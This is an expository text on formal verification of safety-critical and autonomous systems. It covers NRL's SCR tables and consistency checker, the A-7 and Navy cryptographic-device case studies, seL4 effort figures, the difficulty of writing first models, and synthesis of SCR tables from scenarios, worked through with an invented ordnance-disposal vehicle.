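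The flight software of the Navy's A-7 aircraft allows a more direct comparison between tools and people. Two independent review teams had inspected its requirements by hand. In 1996, the consistency checker analysed a revised version of the requirements in a few minutes and found 17 missing cases and 57 places where the tables allowed more than one outcome. The reviewers had missed these errors even though the table format was supposed to make them obvious.

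This is strong evidence that software finds certain errors better than people do. It doesn't show that software could replace the reviewers, because the checker can't verify that a rule is the one people want. A fair comparison would also count the errors the reviewers found that the checker would have missed.

Engineers at two NASA centres had similar experiences. One group found ambiguities and missing assumptions in requirements for the International Space Station. The other, at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, analysed two components of Deep Space 1 that were meant to stop a single fault from disabling the spacecraft.

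### Seven properties proved and one refuted

SCR's clearest success with proof was on a cryptographic device for the US Navy. Heitmeyer and colleagues specified the device in SCR, verified seven security properties, and showed that the specification violated an eighth. Specifying and analysing the device took less than five person-weeks.

Spin, which had needed less than 30 seconds for the weapons panel, ran out of memory on this specification before it found any violation. The proofs came from two deductive tools, NRL's interface to the PVS prover and a property checker called Salsa. Both used invariants that another SCR tool had generated automatically. For the eighth property, the deductive tools returned a pair of states that would violate it. The tools couldn't determine whether the device could ever reach the first state of the pair, so the researchers used the simulator to find a sequence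 of events that led to that state.

These proofs were about a specification, not the device's program. NRL generated some C code from the specification automatically, which reduces the risk of translation mistakes but requires the code generator to be correct. By 2007, according to Heitmeyer, the tools had also helped provide evidence to a certifying authority that a security-critical module of an embedded device keeps its data separate. Certification is a useful test because the authority has no stake in the tools' success.

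### How representative are these cases?

Most of these reports come from people who developed the methods. Engineers outside NRL carried out the Rockwell and NASA projects, which makes those results more independent, although the accounts here are NRL's summaries. Projects in which the tools found nothing, or the team gave up halfway through the specification, are less likely to be published, so the published cases can't be used to estimate how often a method works, only to show that it can.

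The cases also lack comparison groups. Nobody gave the weapons panel's requirements to a second team with the same number of hours but no formal tools, and such a team might also have found the faulty valve logic. Heitmeyer and colleagues think this unlikely, because checking the property by hand would mean following 55 variables through long sequences of events. Their argument is reasonable but untested.

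Three Lockheed Martin sites had used the SCR tools since 1999 for systems including flight control, flight guidance and fire control. Such long use is some further evidence that engineers find the tools useful, but it doesn't show how many defects the tools prevented, and it may partly reflect the cost of changing an established process. An earlier Lockheed project used a version of the SCR notation to specify the flight software of the C-130J transport aircraft in more than 1,000 tables. The project shows that engineers can write very large specifications in this form, but it is not a verification result, because they had little tool support at the time.

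The successes are also concentrated in software with clear rules, such as kernels, control panels and the logic that switches a system between modes. In the weapons panel, seven intervals were enough to describe a pressure reading because the specification compared it with only a few constants. A camera image has millions of values, and nobody can list a few constants that separate images with a pedestrian from images without one. On the Little Bird, the engineers isolated the camera software. This protects the rest of the mission computer from an attacker who controls the camera, but it does not show that the software interprets the scene correctly.

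## Why is the first formal model so hard to obtain?

NRL's work on the weapons panel started from a contractor's draft that was unusually easy to formalise. Developers of an autonomous vehicle usually have to produce the equivalent themselves, which means finding out what the vehicle should do, deciding what to leave out of the model, and describing the surroundings as well as the machine. Some components, such as learned perception, have no short description. Many engineers also doubt that the effort is worthwhile.

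### Finding out what the machine should do

In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) imagine an employer who wants to replace a cleaner with a robot. The employer could specify actions (where and how to sweep), objects (which kinds of dirt to remove, and from where) or results (what the floors and shelves should look like afterwards). Each choice leaves gaps. The robot may have to move small objects or unplug a lamp in the way, and somebody has to decide how much risk of breaking things is acceptable. A requirement that the floor be clear by six o'clock would allow the robot to throw away a child's drawing. Most human cleaners would leave the drawing alone without being told, so the employer has never had to write the rule down.

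A machine with several goals also needs a ranking of them. Harel and colleagues describe a factory vehicle with an urgent and expensive load to deliver and a safety problem that puts the delivery at risk. The right decision depends partly on the business and legal risks to the company that built the vehicle. The production manager, the safety officer and the company's lawyer may each know part of the answer and may disagree.

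Written requirements often conflict, so they don't settle what the model should contain either. For the weapons panel, the 1998 paper described a violation of one of the contractor's six safety properties. In a 2015 talk, Heitmeyer and Leonard reported that the specification violated all six. The contractor had written both the rules and the properties. For the International Space Station, engineers found two serious errors just by translating semi-formal documents about one software module into a formal specification.

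Even people who design a system themselves make many mistakes when they specify it. The seL4 team didn't have to guess at a customer's wishes, but NICTA (2009) counted about 460 bugs that the team found during verification, compared with 16 found earlier by testing. Of the 460, 160 were in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification.

### Deciding what to leave out

Suppose the real version of the toy robot can carry two shells, but its "unload" command puts down only one. In the model, unloading always leads from Loaded to Empty, and an empty robot may go home. A model checker will confirm that the modelled robot never enters the base with ordnance aboard, but the real robot can unload one shell and drive into the base with the other.

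The modeller should have counted the shells, but including every detail would cause state explosion. The right amount of detail depends on the property being checked. Battery levels matter when checking whether a robot can get home, but not when checking whether a loaded robot may enter the base.

The US Navy's cryptographic device shows how a good choice can save a lot of work. *Verifying a Separation Kernel for a Cryptographic Device* (Heitmeyer, 2002) describes plans to verify the second version of the device, which handles data at many security levels on separate channels. A small program called a separation kernel enforces the policy that data never flows from one channel to another.

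The channels share a memory area for encryption algorithms and keys, and the device copies an algorithm and a key from there whenever an operator configures a channel. A model has to include that shared area, because it is a possible route between channels. But it can leave out how the encryption works, because a badly encrypted message that stays in its own channel doesn't violate the policy. NRL had two proposals for obtaining the model, which were to work down from the requirements or to work up from the kernel.

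*Applying Formal Methods to a Certifiably Secure Software System* (Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues, 2008) probably describes the outcome of the same project, since it reports on a separation kernel in an embedded system that had to pass the same type of security evaluation. The researchers built a compact model containing only the information needed to reason about the security properties. They then divided the code into three categories, only one of which, less than 10% of the code, needed formal verification. The proofs for the rest were relatively trivial. This reduction in work depended on people who understood which parts of the system could affect separation. Proving that the device encrypts messages correctly would require a different model.

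Physical detail raises the same problem. Luckcuck cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues of 33 bugs that occurred in a robot's field trials. The researchers could reproduce all but one in a simulation with crude terrain, which suggests that many faults don't depend on fine physical detail. But they already knew what the bugs were, and a modeller who starts from nothing has to guess which details will matter. Luckcuck compares this skill to that of writing good tests or simulations.

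### Describing the surroundings

The first version of the Navy's device had simple surroundings, and its designers could list everything it would respond to because they had chosen those things themselves. Heitmeyer's list of its security properties mentions a switch that erases the keys, a primary and a backup power supply that can deliver too much or too little voltage, and tampering. One property is that the device erases its keys if someone tampers with it.

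Developers can't control what a vehicle will meet on the road. Even for a robot that only parks cars, Harel and colleagues ask whether it would notice a child left in the back seat or a pet asleep under a parked car, and what it would do next. They also ask what it would do if somebody ran after it, shouting at it to stop. A road vehicle also has to deal with hand signals from police officers, badly marked diversions, and passengers who want to get out where there is no safe place to stop.

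These conditions can occur together, so the number of combinations is enormous. A computer can search combinations of the conditions somebody has listed, if there are not too many, but even a fast one can't search conditions that nobody thought of.

People may also change their behavior once autonomous systems are in use. Harel and colleagues note that drivers and pedestrians might keep further away from an autonomous vehicle than from an ordinary one, or might take more liberties with it. An accurate model of how pedestrians cross the road today could therefore become wrong because the vehicle it was built for changes how they cross.

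Luckcuck and his colleagues had earlier surveyed formal work on robots. In his summary of the challenges, he calls the operating environment arguably the biggest one outside the system itself. The *reality gap* is the difference between the modelled environment and the real world.

### Components without a short description

Luckcuck distinguishes *symbolic* artificial intelligence, which uses explicit statements and rules, from *sub-symbolic* artificial intelligence, such as neural networks, which draws inferences from large amounts of data. An engineer can copy a symbolic rule such as "brake if a person is within stopping distance" into a formal model almost unchanged.

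A neural network is also an exact mathematical function, so in one sense it comes with its own formal model, but developers still need a property to check it against. A prover can't check that "the network reports a pedestrian whenever the image contains one" until somebody defines which arrays of pixel values contain a pedestrian. Developers train networks to detect pedestrians because they can't write that definition.

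Researchers can check more limited properties. One that Luckcuck mentions is whether a network could classify two inputs differently although they look identical to a person. A common way to make this precise is to take an image x, a network f and a small distance ε, and require that

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The formula uses the distance between the two images as a proxy for whether they look identical. Consistency is worth checking, because a network that changes its answer after an invisible change to the image is unreliable. But a network that labels every image "empty road" also satisfies the formula, which doesn't require the answers to be correct.

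### Engineers who doubt that it pays

Heitmeyer and Leonard, citing a 1998 paper by Heitmeyer, write that practitioners find formal notations hard to understand and apply, and don't think that formal models scale or are cost-effective. In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems (Extended Version)*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) similarly write that many practitioners have never heard of formal methods, and that those who know of them often dismiss them as too hard for mainstream projects. These general impressions from specialists are plausible, but they don't show what share of engineers hold these views, or whether engineers who have tried the methods agree.

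Luckcuck thinks part of the problem is that myths about formal methods, some favourable and some critical, have persisted even though researchers wrote papers against them in 1990 and 1995. In *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods*, Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock (2018) treat the threats to adoption in robotics as a research problem in their own right and propose both empirical work and new theory.

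Some evidence counters the doubts about scale. Heitmeyer and Leonard quote a Lockheed Martin user who was supporting nearly 1,500 models in SCR and called the tools "invaluable" for finding defects in requirements. But this is only one company's experience. More than 100 organisations had installed the SCR tools by 2002, but installing a tool takes much less commitment than building a model with it, and Heitmeyer listed only five completed pilot projects at the time, two of them NRL's own.

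Some companies have models but can't use them for proof. Heitmeyer and Leonard report that existing models are often in languages without a formal semantics, so two engineers can read the same diagram differently and a theorem prover can't process it. Other models are so close to the program code that they are little help in reasoning about what the system is for.

### Where the effort goes

NRL's work on the first version of the Navy's cryptographic device started from prose requirements and took less than five person-weeks. According to Heitmeyer's 2002 account, the prover confirmed each true property in a few seconds to a few minutes, so its running time was a tiny part of the work. The researchers also had to turn the prose into tables, debug the tables with the consistency checker, the simulator and Spin, and state the security properties precisely.

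For seL4, by contrast, most of the effort went into verification. NICTA reported two person-years for design, two weeks for writing the first C version, and two months for debugging and testing. Verifying the kernel took another 12 person-years, and the team spent 10 more on general-purpose proof frameworks. NICTA put the total at 25 person-years and estimated that repeating the verification would take six. Building a similar kernel by traditional engineering would take four to six.

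The two projects differ because NRL's proofs were about a specification, while the seL4 team had to connect its specification to every line of the C code. The first model is therefore the main obstacle for a team that wants to check requirements or a design, but a team that wants to verify a program can put far more work into the proof than into the model. Vehicle developers might have to do a lot of work on both.

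Huang and colleagues looked for verified systems in practical use by searching the literature and sending out a questionnaire, which brought in responses on 20 systems, 10 of them relevant. Their table covers 32 systems and gives the effort for 24, of which 13 took two person-years or less. At the other extreme, the software for the Sizewell B nuclear power station took 250 person-years for 150,000 lines. The Eurofighter Typhoon project took 1.5 person-years for 35,000 lines, so Sizewell B needed nearly 40 times as much effort per line. The size of a program is therefore a poor guide to the effort needed to verify it.

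The table is less useful for estimating how much work a first model takes, because it doesn't separate modelling from proof. It also includes only systems that developers verified and then deployed, so it leaves out any team that gave up on its model. Most of the 32 systems are compilers, software libraries, operating systems and network applications, whose surroundings are much easier to describe than a street, and none is a robot or a road vehicle.

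### Are autonomous systems too complex to model?

Harel, Marron and Sifakis argue that effort is only part of the problem. They write that current practices can't deliver the trustworthiness that the next generation of autonomous systems will need. Harel invented statecharts, a widely used notation for state machines, and Sifakis shared a Turing Award for his part in developing model checking.

They argue that a specification can fail in several ways before anyone tries to prove anything. Developers can't foresee many of the conditions the system will meet. They can foresee others, such as the whims of a cyclist who weaves between the road and the pavement, but have no adequate language for describing them. And sometimes they can describe a condition but don't know what the system should do about it. In the case of the child in the parked car, for example, they may not know whether the robot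 should stay where it is, drive back to the owner or call for help.

Harel and colleagues argue that many of the challenges they identify would remain even if a system used no machine learning, or if researchers had solved all the open problems of machine learning. They want a shared engineering foundation that combines models with learned components, including common vocabularies of objects, properties and actions that developers in new areas could extend.

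The argument's examples are convincing about complete specifications but less so about individual properties. The braking rule for ground robots assumes only that obstacles move no faster than some limit and that the robot detects them. It doesn't need to list children, pets or cyclists, and it also covers kinds of obstacle that nobody has thought of. A proof based on the rule can be useful even if no one writes a full description of a street.

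Such general rules have limits. In one of Harel and colleagues' examples, a factory worker drops a contact lens that the delivery vehicle can't see, so the braking rule won't protect the lens. The rule also doesn't specify how a vehicle should respond to a police officer's signal, because the right response depends on what the signal means as well as where the officer is standing.

Luckcuck replies that developers should verify the parts of a system that allow it and use other methods for the rest. He recommends symbolic techniques for high-level decisions and planning, where engineers can inspect the rules. Developers should confine neural networks to tasks that suit them better, such as recognising objects, and design the system so that their mistakes don't spread to its overall behaviour. They can then combine proofs about the decisions with tests and simulations of everything else.

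This division fits Harel and colleagues' own account of what an autonomous system does. In their terms, *perception* interprets the sensor data, and *reflection* uses the result to maintain an internal picture of the surroundings. *Goal management* selects the goals that matter in the current situation, and *planning* works out how to achieve them. An engineer could prove that the planner brakes whenever the internal picture contains a person within stopping distance, but testers would still have to find out how often the picture is missing someone who is there.

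This helps because the testers no longer have to look for mistakes in the braking decision at the same time. But it answers only part of the objection. The rules for choosing between goals belong to the decision-making layer, so engineers can verify them only after somebody has decided what the parking robot should do about the child. Harel and colleagues also list a fifth function, *self-adaptation*, in which a system adjusts its own goals and planning as it learns. A proof about the original rules may not cover the adjusted ones. And a developer who trains a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands has no separate decision-making layer to verify.

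### What could better tools change?

Tools help most with the notation. Luckcuck describes FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, which lets engineers write requirements in structured English and translates them into temporal logic, a mathematical language for stating what must happen and when. Engineers still have to know what to require, but they don't have to learn the logic first.

Tools can also help simplify a model, as they did for the weapons panel, but they can only work on details already in it. If the modeller never counted the shells on the toy robot, no tool that takes only the model as input can reveal that there might be two.

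The same limit applies to requirements. A consistency checker can show that no rule covers a situation, such as a worker shouting "stop" while the delivery vehicle is halfway up a ramp. People still have to decide what the vehicle should do, because stopping and carrying on might both be dangerous.

With a shared vocabulary for the surroundings, developers wouldn't have to describe cyclists and diversions again for every project, but the vocabulary would contain only what somebody had thought to add. Better provers could check larger learned perception networks or larger changes to an image, but they still couldn't prove that a network finds every pedestrian unless somebody supplied the missing formal definition of a pedestrian.

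A tool might still make it much easier to get started. Heitmeyer and Leonard observe that developers struggle to create SCR's tables but can easily extend and modify existing ones. If they are right, even an incomplete first model would be valuable, because engineers could correct it rather than start from scratch. They therefore want to generate the first model from scenarios. Other researchers try to learn it from a running system or have a language model draft it.

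## How is a formal model synthesized from scenarios?

In NRL's method, an engineer writes down some example runs of the system, draws a diagram of its modes, and specifies a few constraints. A tool then generates a first set of SCR tables. *High Assurance Human-Centric Decision Systems* (2013) introduced the technique for a system that controls unmanned aircraft. Two years later, Heitmeyer and Leonard applied it to a Navy ground vehicle still under development.

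The two 2015 papers that describe the method in full are not openly available. Most public information about it comes from NRL's slides and the papers' abstracts, which describe the inputs, steps and results but not the algorithms.

### Variables, events and tables

An SCR model describes a system by what it observes and what it changes. *Monitored variables* are quantities in the surroundings that affect the system, such as the water pressure in a reactor's cooling circuit. *Controlled variables* are quantities that the system sets, such as whether safety injection is on.

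Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw (1996), in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, use some variables for the real quantities and separate ones for what the sensors report and what the software sends to its output devices. Engineers can then write the required behaviour as if sensors were perfect, and add timing and accuracy requirements afterwards.

Modes and *terms* make the tables shorter. A term is a named quantity that several tables can use, such as "Overridden" for when the operator has blocked safety injection.

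A *condition* is a statement about a single state, such as "the pressure is below Low". An *event* is a change from one state to the next. If c is the truth of a condition before a step and c′ its truth afterwards, Heitmeyer defines the basic event as

@T(c) = ¬c ∧ c′.

The event occurs only if c was false and has just become true. A *conditioned event* also requires some condition d to hold before the step:

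@T(c) WHEN d = ¬c ∧ c′ ∧ d.

For example, the event @T(Block = On) WHEN Reset = Off occurs when the operator turns the Block switch on while the Reset switch is off. It can't occur if Block is already on. The 1996 model assumes that exactly one monitored variable changes at each step.

Everything that isn't a monitored variable gets its value from a table. The safety injection system has one table of each kind:

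- A *mode transition table* gives the new mode for an old mode and an event. In TooLow, the event @T(pressure ≥ Low) leads to Permitted.
- An *event table* gives the new value of a variable for a mode and an event. In TooLow or Permitted, @T(Block = On) WHEN Reset = Off makes Overridden true.
- A *condition table* gives the value of a variable for a mode and a condition, whether or not anything has just changed. The rule that safety injection is on only in TooLow, and only if Overridden is false, takes this form.

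Mode transition tables and event tables list only the events that change a mode or variable. After any other event, the mode or variable keeps its old value. This keeps the tables short, since most events change few variables. But a reader can't tell from the tables whether an event was forgotten or was left out because it should have no effect.

### What the engineer supplies

Many engineers already write scenarios as *Message Sequence Charts*. Each chart has a vertical line for each participant and arrows for the messages between them, with time running down the page. Heitmeyer (2013), in *Modeling and Specifying Requirements for Safety-Critical Systems*, lists several problems with building a model from these charts. The charts have no state variables, no formal meaning and no way to express a guard, which is a condition that must hold for a step to happen. It is also unclear how to combine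 several charts. She considers the models that earlier researchers synthesized from scenarios unreadable and hard to scale, though her slides give no supporting measurements.

NRL's alternative is a *Moded Scenarios Description*, which has three parts:

- *Event Sequence Charts* look like Message Sequence Charts. Each one describes an example run as a sequence of events.
- A *mode diagram* shows the modes and the possible transitions between them. Numeric labels link the diagram to the charts, so the charts become parts of one larger behaviour instead of separate stories.
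- A *scenario constraint* gives the initial values of the variables, defines constants and invariants, and states the assumptions and the properties that the system should have.

The mode diagram is extra work, but Heitmeyer points out that many systems are already documented in terms of modes. Her examples are the flight program of a Navy aircraft, a software module of the International Space Station, and ArduPilot, a drone autopilot that is always in one of six navigation modes during flight.

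### From charts to tables

The work divides between people and tools roughly as follows:

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write example runs as Event Sequence Charts | Engineer |
| Draw the mode diagram and link it to the charts | Engineer |
| Write the scenario constraint | Engineer |
| Generate a function for the mode transitions and one for each controlled variable | Tool |
| Assemble the functions and other components into an SCR model | Tool |
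| Check that the model is well formed | Tool |
| Correct the errors | Engineer |
| Check the model against its properties | Tool, with human help for some proofs |
| Judge whether the model and its assumptions are right | People, using the simulator |

Let M be the set of modes, E the set of events and TY(c) the set of values that a controlled variable c can take. In the slides by Heitmeyer and Leonard, the generated functions have the forms

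F: M × E → M for the mode transitions, and

F_c: M × E → TY(c) for each controlled variable c.

The first function is a mode transition table and the second is an event table. The slides also show lists of variables, types, modes and events between the scenarios and these functions. A person has to supply at least some of the types, because a scenario contains only the values that occur in it. If a sensor can report a fault but no scenario includes one, no algorithm can infer from the scenarios that the fault value exists.

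According to the acknowledgments in *Building high assurance human-centric decision systems*, Carolyn Gasarch of NRL built the prototype tool and Michael Thomas of the University of Maryland applied it to ground vehicles. The slides and abstracts don't report how many scenarios the vehicle model needed, how large the model was or how long the work took. They show that the method can produce a model of a real vehicle, but not whether it takes less work than writing the tables by hand.

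### An invented ordnance-disposal vehicle

The need for a model of such a vehicle is plausible, since Heitmeyer's 2013 slides mention a then-recent incident in which an unmanned ground vehicle dragged an improvised bomb towards the disposal team. The vehicle described here is invented and much simpler than NRL's. It collects a shell from a field, takes it to a disposal pit and returns to base. It has four modes. The navigation software drives it to the shell in Fetching, to the pit in Carrying and to the base in Returning. In Idle, it stays where it is.

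| Variable | Meaning | Values (initial value first) |
|---|---|---|
| mOrder | The operator's switch | Home, Fetch |
| mLoad | Whether ordnance is aboard | No, Yes |
| mPlace | Where the vehicle is | Base, Field, Pit |
| mPerson | Whether somebody is close to the vehicle | Far, Near |
| cDrive | Whether the vehicle may move | Off, On |

The first four variables are monitored and cDrive is controlled. The engineer writes three scenarios:

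- *Delivery.* The operator turns the switch to Fetch and the vehicle sets out. It picks up a shell in the field, drives to the pit and unloads there. It then returns to the base, where its drive goes off.
- *Recall.* The vehicle is on its way to a shell when the operator turns the switch back to Home. It returns to the base empty.
- *Bystander.* The vehicle is carrying a shell when somebody comes close. It stops, and it drives on once the person has moved away.

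Delivery and Recall contain all the mode changes:

| Old mode | Event | New mode | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | @T(mOrder = Fetch) | Fetching | Delivery, Recall |
| Fetching | @T(mLoad = Yes) | Carrying | Delivery |
| Fetching | @T(mOrder = Home) | Returning | Recall |
| Carrying | @T(mLoad = No) WHEN mPlace = Pit | Returning | Delivery |
| Returning | @T(mPlace = Base) | Idle | Delivery, Recall |

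The engineer has to supply the condition "WHEN mPlace = Pit" because one example run can't show which facts matter. When the vehicle unloads in the Delivery scenario, it is at the pit, nobody is near it and the operator's switch is still on Fetch, but only the first fact should be a condition for going home. Message Sequence Charts have no guards for marking such a condition, which is a serious drawback.

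The scenarios also determine when the drive goes on and off:

| Mode before the event | cDrive becomes On | cDrive becomes Off |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | @T(mOrder = Fetch) | Never |
| Fetching | Never | Never |
| Carrying | @T(mPerson = Far) | @T(mPerson = Near) |
| Returning | Never | @T(mPlace = Base) |

The safety property, which the engineer writes in the scenario constraint, is that the vehicle is never in the base with ordnance aboard:

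¬(mPlace = Base ∧ mLoad = Yes).

The constraint also depends on assumptions, because the tables don't describe how the vehicle moves or how ordnance gets onto it. The engineer assumes that ordnance comes aboard only in the field, that the vehicle moves only while cDrive is On, and that it enters the base only in Returning. The last assumption is about the navigation software. If that software ever routed the vehicle through the base on the way to the pit, the vehicle could violate the constraint despite a proof about the tables.

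### Two checks on a row

The consistency checker looks for problems that would be errors in any SCR model, whatever the system is for. Its two main checks concern the entries in a table row, such as the conditions c₁, c₂, …, cₙ in a row of a condition table, each of which leads to a different value of the variable.

- *Disjointness*: cᵢ ∧ cⱼ is always false for any two different entries, so the row never gives two values at once.
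- *Coverage*: c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₙ is always true, so the row always gives a value.

Heitmeyer and colleagues illustrate disjointness and coverage with a faulty version of the safety injection table. One row has "Overridden" under both On and Off, where one of the entries should be "not Overridden". The row violates disjointness because it gives both values when Overridden is true, and it violates coverage because it gives no value when Overridden is false.

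The tool turns each check into a logical formula and tests whether the formula is true in every case. It examines one row at a time, so it avoids state explosion. When a check fails, the tool displays the faulty row and a situation in which it goes wrong.

The disjointness check also applies to the events in mode transition tables and event tables. In the ordnance vehicle's mode transition table, only Fetching has two outgoing transitions. Their events, @T(mLoad = Yes) and @T(mOrder = Home), involve different monitored variables. Only one of these variables can change in a step, so the events never coincide and the check succeeds.

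The checker also looks for syntax and type errors, undefined or uninitialized variables, and circular definitions. A *reachability* check confirms that some chain of rows leads from the initial mode to every other mode.

### Errors in the A-7 requirements

These two checks produced the A-7 results above, for a flight program with more than 16,000 lines of assembly code. *Consistency Checks for SCR-Style Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer and Labaw, 1993) reported the first experiments. The 1996 figures come from an improved checker, which found more errors in the mode transition tables because it no longer stopped at the first overlap between two groups of events.

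| | Condition tables | Mode transition tables |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 36 tables with 98 rows | 3 tables with 700 rows and 48 modes |
| Checks on the entries | Disjointness and coverage | Disjointness only |
| Errors reported | 19 | 57 |
| Result after review | 17 real errors, all missing cases | Many real errors, but probably a few false alarms |
| Computing time | 30 seconds | 170 seconds |

Checking syntax and types took another 45 seconds.

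Nine of the 17 missing cases arose because the tables specified what should happen before and after an operation called slewing, but not during it. Three arose because the revised document divided steering into four phases where an earlier one had three, and nobody had updated all the tables. Four more came from tables that left out some submodes of a test mode, and the last came from two conditions about the range to the target that didn't cover every possibility. The two false alarms involved combined settings of two input devices. The tool didn't take into account that the three values in the table were the only possible ones, and the researchers confirmed by hand that the rows were correct.

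For the mode transition tables, the checker compared 4,319 pairs of events that led from the same mode to different new modes. Most comparisons were trivial, and the other 1,691 needed logical analysis. The checker found 57 overlaps, 54 of them in the table for weapons modes. Many of those 54 came from older prose requirements. One of the other three concerned an aircraft navigating in Inertial mode between 70 and 80 degrees of latitude. With certain other settings, the arrival of a Doppler signal could put the system into either of two modes. Heitmeyer and colleagues think a few of the 57 are not errors, because the events may be physically impossible.

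All 17 errors in the condition tables were missing cases. Heitmeyer and colleagues explain that a reviewer can spot an overlap from the table alone, but spotting a missing case requires knowing every value the variable can take, and the A-7 document listed these values elsewhere or not at all. A program that looks up the values has a clear advantage, as long as somebody has listed them correctly.

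### Does the checker find what the scenarios leave out?

Heitmeyer and Leonard accept that a model generated from scenarios is "inherently incomplete". They chose SCR partly because its consistency checker "automatically finds incompleteness in a model". This is true of some omissions. The reachability check will report a fault mode in the mode diagram that no transition leads to. The checker will also report a controlled variable that has no table or a missing initial value.

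The checker won't necessarily report a forgotten transition. In the 1996 paper, coverage applies only to condition tables. For mode transition tables and event tables, Heitmeyer and colleagues fill every gap by "assigning a variable its old value". An event without a row is therefore defined to change nothing, and the checker has no error to report.

This matters for synthesis because the functions in NRL's slides are mode transition tables and event tables. Under the 1996 rules, the coverage check that found all 17 missing cases in the A-7 requirements would not apply to these tables. The 2015 slides say the checker detects violations of "completeness" but don't define the word. NRL may have added a stricter check by then, but it would have to treat an unlisted event as a possible mistake, even though the notation defines what an unlisted event means.

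The tables for the ordnance vehicle pass all the checks in the 1996 paper, yet they contain at least three serious gaps:

- The operator recalls the vehicle just as it is picking up a shell. The order arrives first, so the vehicle goes from Fetching to Returning, and a moment later mLoad becomes Yes. Returning has no row for this event. The vehicle stays in Returning and drives into the base with the shell.
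- Somebody steps in front of the vehicle while it is empty. The Bystander scenario took place in Carrying, so only Carrying has events for people coming close. In Fetching and Returning, cDrive stays On.
- The operator turns the switch to Fetch and straight back to Home, before the vehicle has left the base. The vehicle goes to Fetching and then to Returning. It should now become Idle, but @T(mPlace = Base) occurs only when the vehicle *arrives* at the base, and it is already there. Because Returning has no row for a new order either, the vehicle also ignores the switch from then on.

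Other missing rows are harmless. If the operator turns the switch to Home while the vehicle is in Carrying, the vehicle ignores the order and continues to the pit, which is what everyone in the base would want. A reader can't tell from the table whether the engineer intended this or never thought about it.

One remedy would be to make the engineer specify the system's response to every possible input event. Heitmeyer and colleagues describe a checker that requires this of specifications in another notation, the Requirements State Machine Language (RSML). Researchers applied the checker to large parts of the requirements for TCAS II, a collision avoidance system for commercial aircraft, and found errors that an extensive manual review had missed.

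This strictness gives the engineer more to write. The ordnance vehicle's monitored variables have nine values in total, so there are nine basic events and, with four modes, 36 combinations of mode and event. The mode transition table lists five of these, and the engineer would have to consider the other 31, many of which are impossible or irrelevant. That is an afternoon's work for this vehicle, but the number grows quickly with more modes and variables. Considering every combination also loses part of the appeal of scenarios, which is that people don't have to think of everything in advance.

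Checking properties catches some of the gaps. The recall during a pickup violates the safety property, so a model checker would return that run as a counterexample. The engineer could then add a row that takes the vehicle from Returning to Carrying when mLoad becomes Yes. With this row, the property holds under the three assumptions. Ordnance comes aboard only in the field, where the vehicle is always in Fetching, Carrying or Returning, so a loaded vehicle always ends up in Carrying. It leaves Carrying only after unloading and never enters the base in that mode.

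The other two gaps don't violate this property, so the engineer would have to think of more properties. "The vehicle's drive is never on while somebody is near" would expose the problem with bystanders. The natural property for the vehicle stuck in Returning is that it eventually becomes Idle after every recall. This isn't an invariant, because no single state violates it. In 2007 Heitmeyer reported that NRL was using the model checker Spin only for invariants.

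The engineer could also rewrite the rule for cDrive as a condition table:

| Mode | cDrive = On | cDrive = Off |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | False | True |
| Fetching, Carrying, Returning | mPerson = Far | mPerson = Near |

A condition table has to include every mode, so the engineer can no longer overlook what happens when somebody approaches an empty vehicle. The coverage check now applies too. If the real sensor can also report "Unknown" and the engineer adds this value to the type of mPerson, the checker will report that the second row has no entry for it, which is the same kind of error as the missing slewing cases in the A-7 tables. But if nobody adds "Unknown", the checker will accept the row as complete.

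When no check covers a gap, people have to notice the wrong behaviour themselves, for instance by running the model in the simulator. Each correction may also break one of the original scenarios. *Analyzing Behavioural Scenarios over Tabular Specifications Using Model Checking* (2014) describes a tool that could help with this. The tool starts from existing SCR tables, rather than synthesizing them from scenarios, and uses a model checker to analyse scenarios over them. The paper uses a pacemaker as its example.

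## What do scenarios leave out, and how do other methods fill it in?

The Delivery scenario for the ordnance vehicle shows one trip, so it fits both a vehicle that makes the trip whenever the operator orders one and a vehicle that ignores the second order. A finite set of examples always fits many models, so every synthesis method needs a rule for choosing among them. NRL's rule is that an event without a table row changes nothing. Other methods involve more guessing, require more answers from the engineer, or leave the gaps visible.

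### When are two moments the same state?

A message sequence chart takes each component through a series of moments, one between each message and the next. If a tool keeps all these moments separate, the model can only replay the charts. Tools generalize by treating moments in different charts as the same state, so that a component can follow one chart to that state and then continue along another. Merging too many moments produces unwanted behaviour.

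Uchitel, Kramer and Magee (2003), in *Synthesis of Behavioral Models from Scenarios*, compare their rule for merging moments with the rules of two other methods. The SCED tool merges two moments if the component is about to send the same message at both, unless the merged state would have an ambiguous next step. Whittle and Schumann ask the engineer for conditions that hold before and after each message. Their algorithm works out the values of some variables at each moment, and merges moments in different charts that follow the same message and have the same values. Uchitel and colleagues' method merges moments only when the engineer specifies it, either by giving both the same label or by drawing a *high-level chart* that shows which charts may follow which.

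This gives the engineer more work, but every assumption is visible in the charts. Uchitel and colleagues also show how to express the effects of the other two rules as labels, but their simple translation for SCED fails if the component has ambiguous choices.

*Synthesis of Software Design Models* (Shokry, 2013) uses modes, as NRL does. It divides each scenario by the modes the scenario passes through, then merges the pieces into one model. Its case studies include a steam boiler controller and a mine pump.

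Uchitel and colleagues' main example is a cash machine system with four components: the user, the machine, the bank, and a consortium that passes requests to the bank. In one chart the bank replies that the account is bad, and in another that the password is bad. Without a shared label, the consortium's model has two states after the request to the bank, and each accepts only one of these replies. The model would enter one of these states before the bank had answered. The label merges the two states, so the consortium can accept either reply.

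The tool builds one state machine for each component. It cuts the component's line in each chart at the labels and uses the high-level chart to find which pieces can follow which. Pieces that start from the same label become alternatives. With B charts and S labelled states, the tool builds at most (B + S)³ pieces before simplifying the result.

The whole system is the *parallel composition* of the components, C₁ ∥ C₂ ∥ … ∥ Cₙ. Components that share a message must take the step for that message together, and a component can take any other step on its own.

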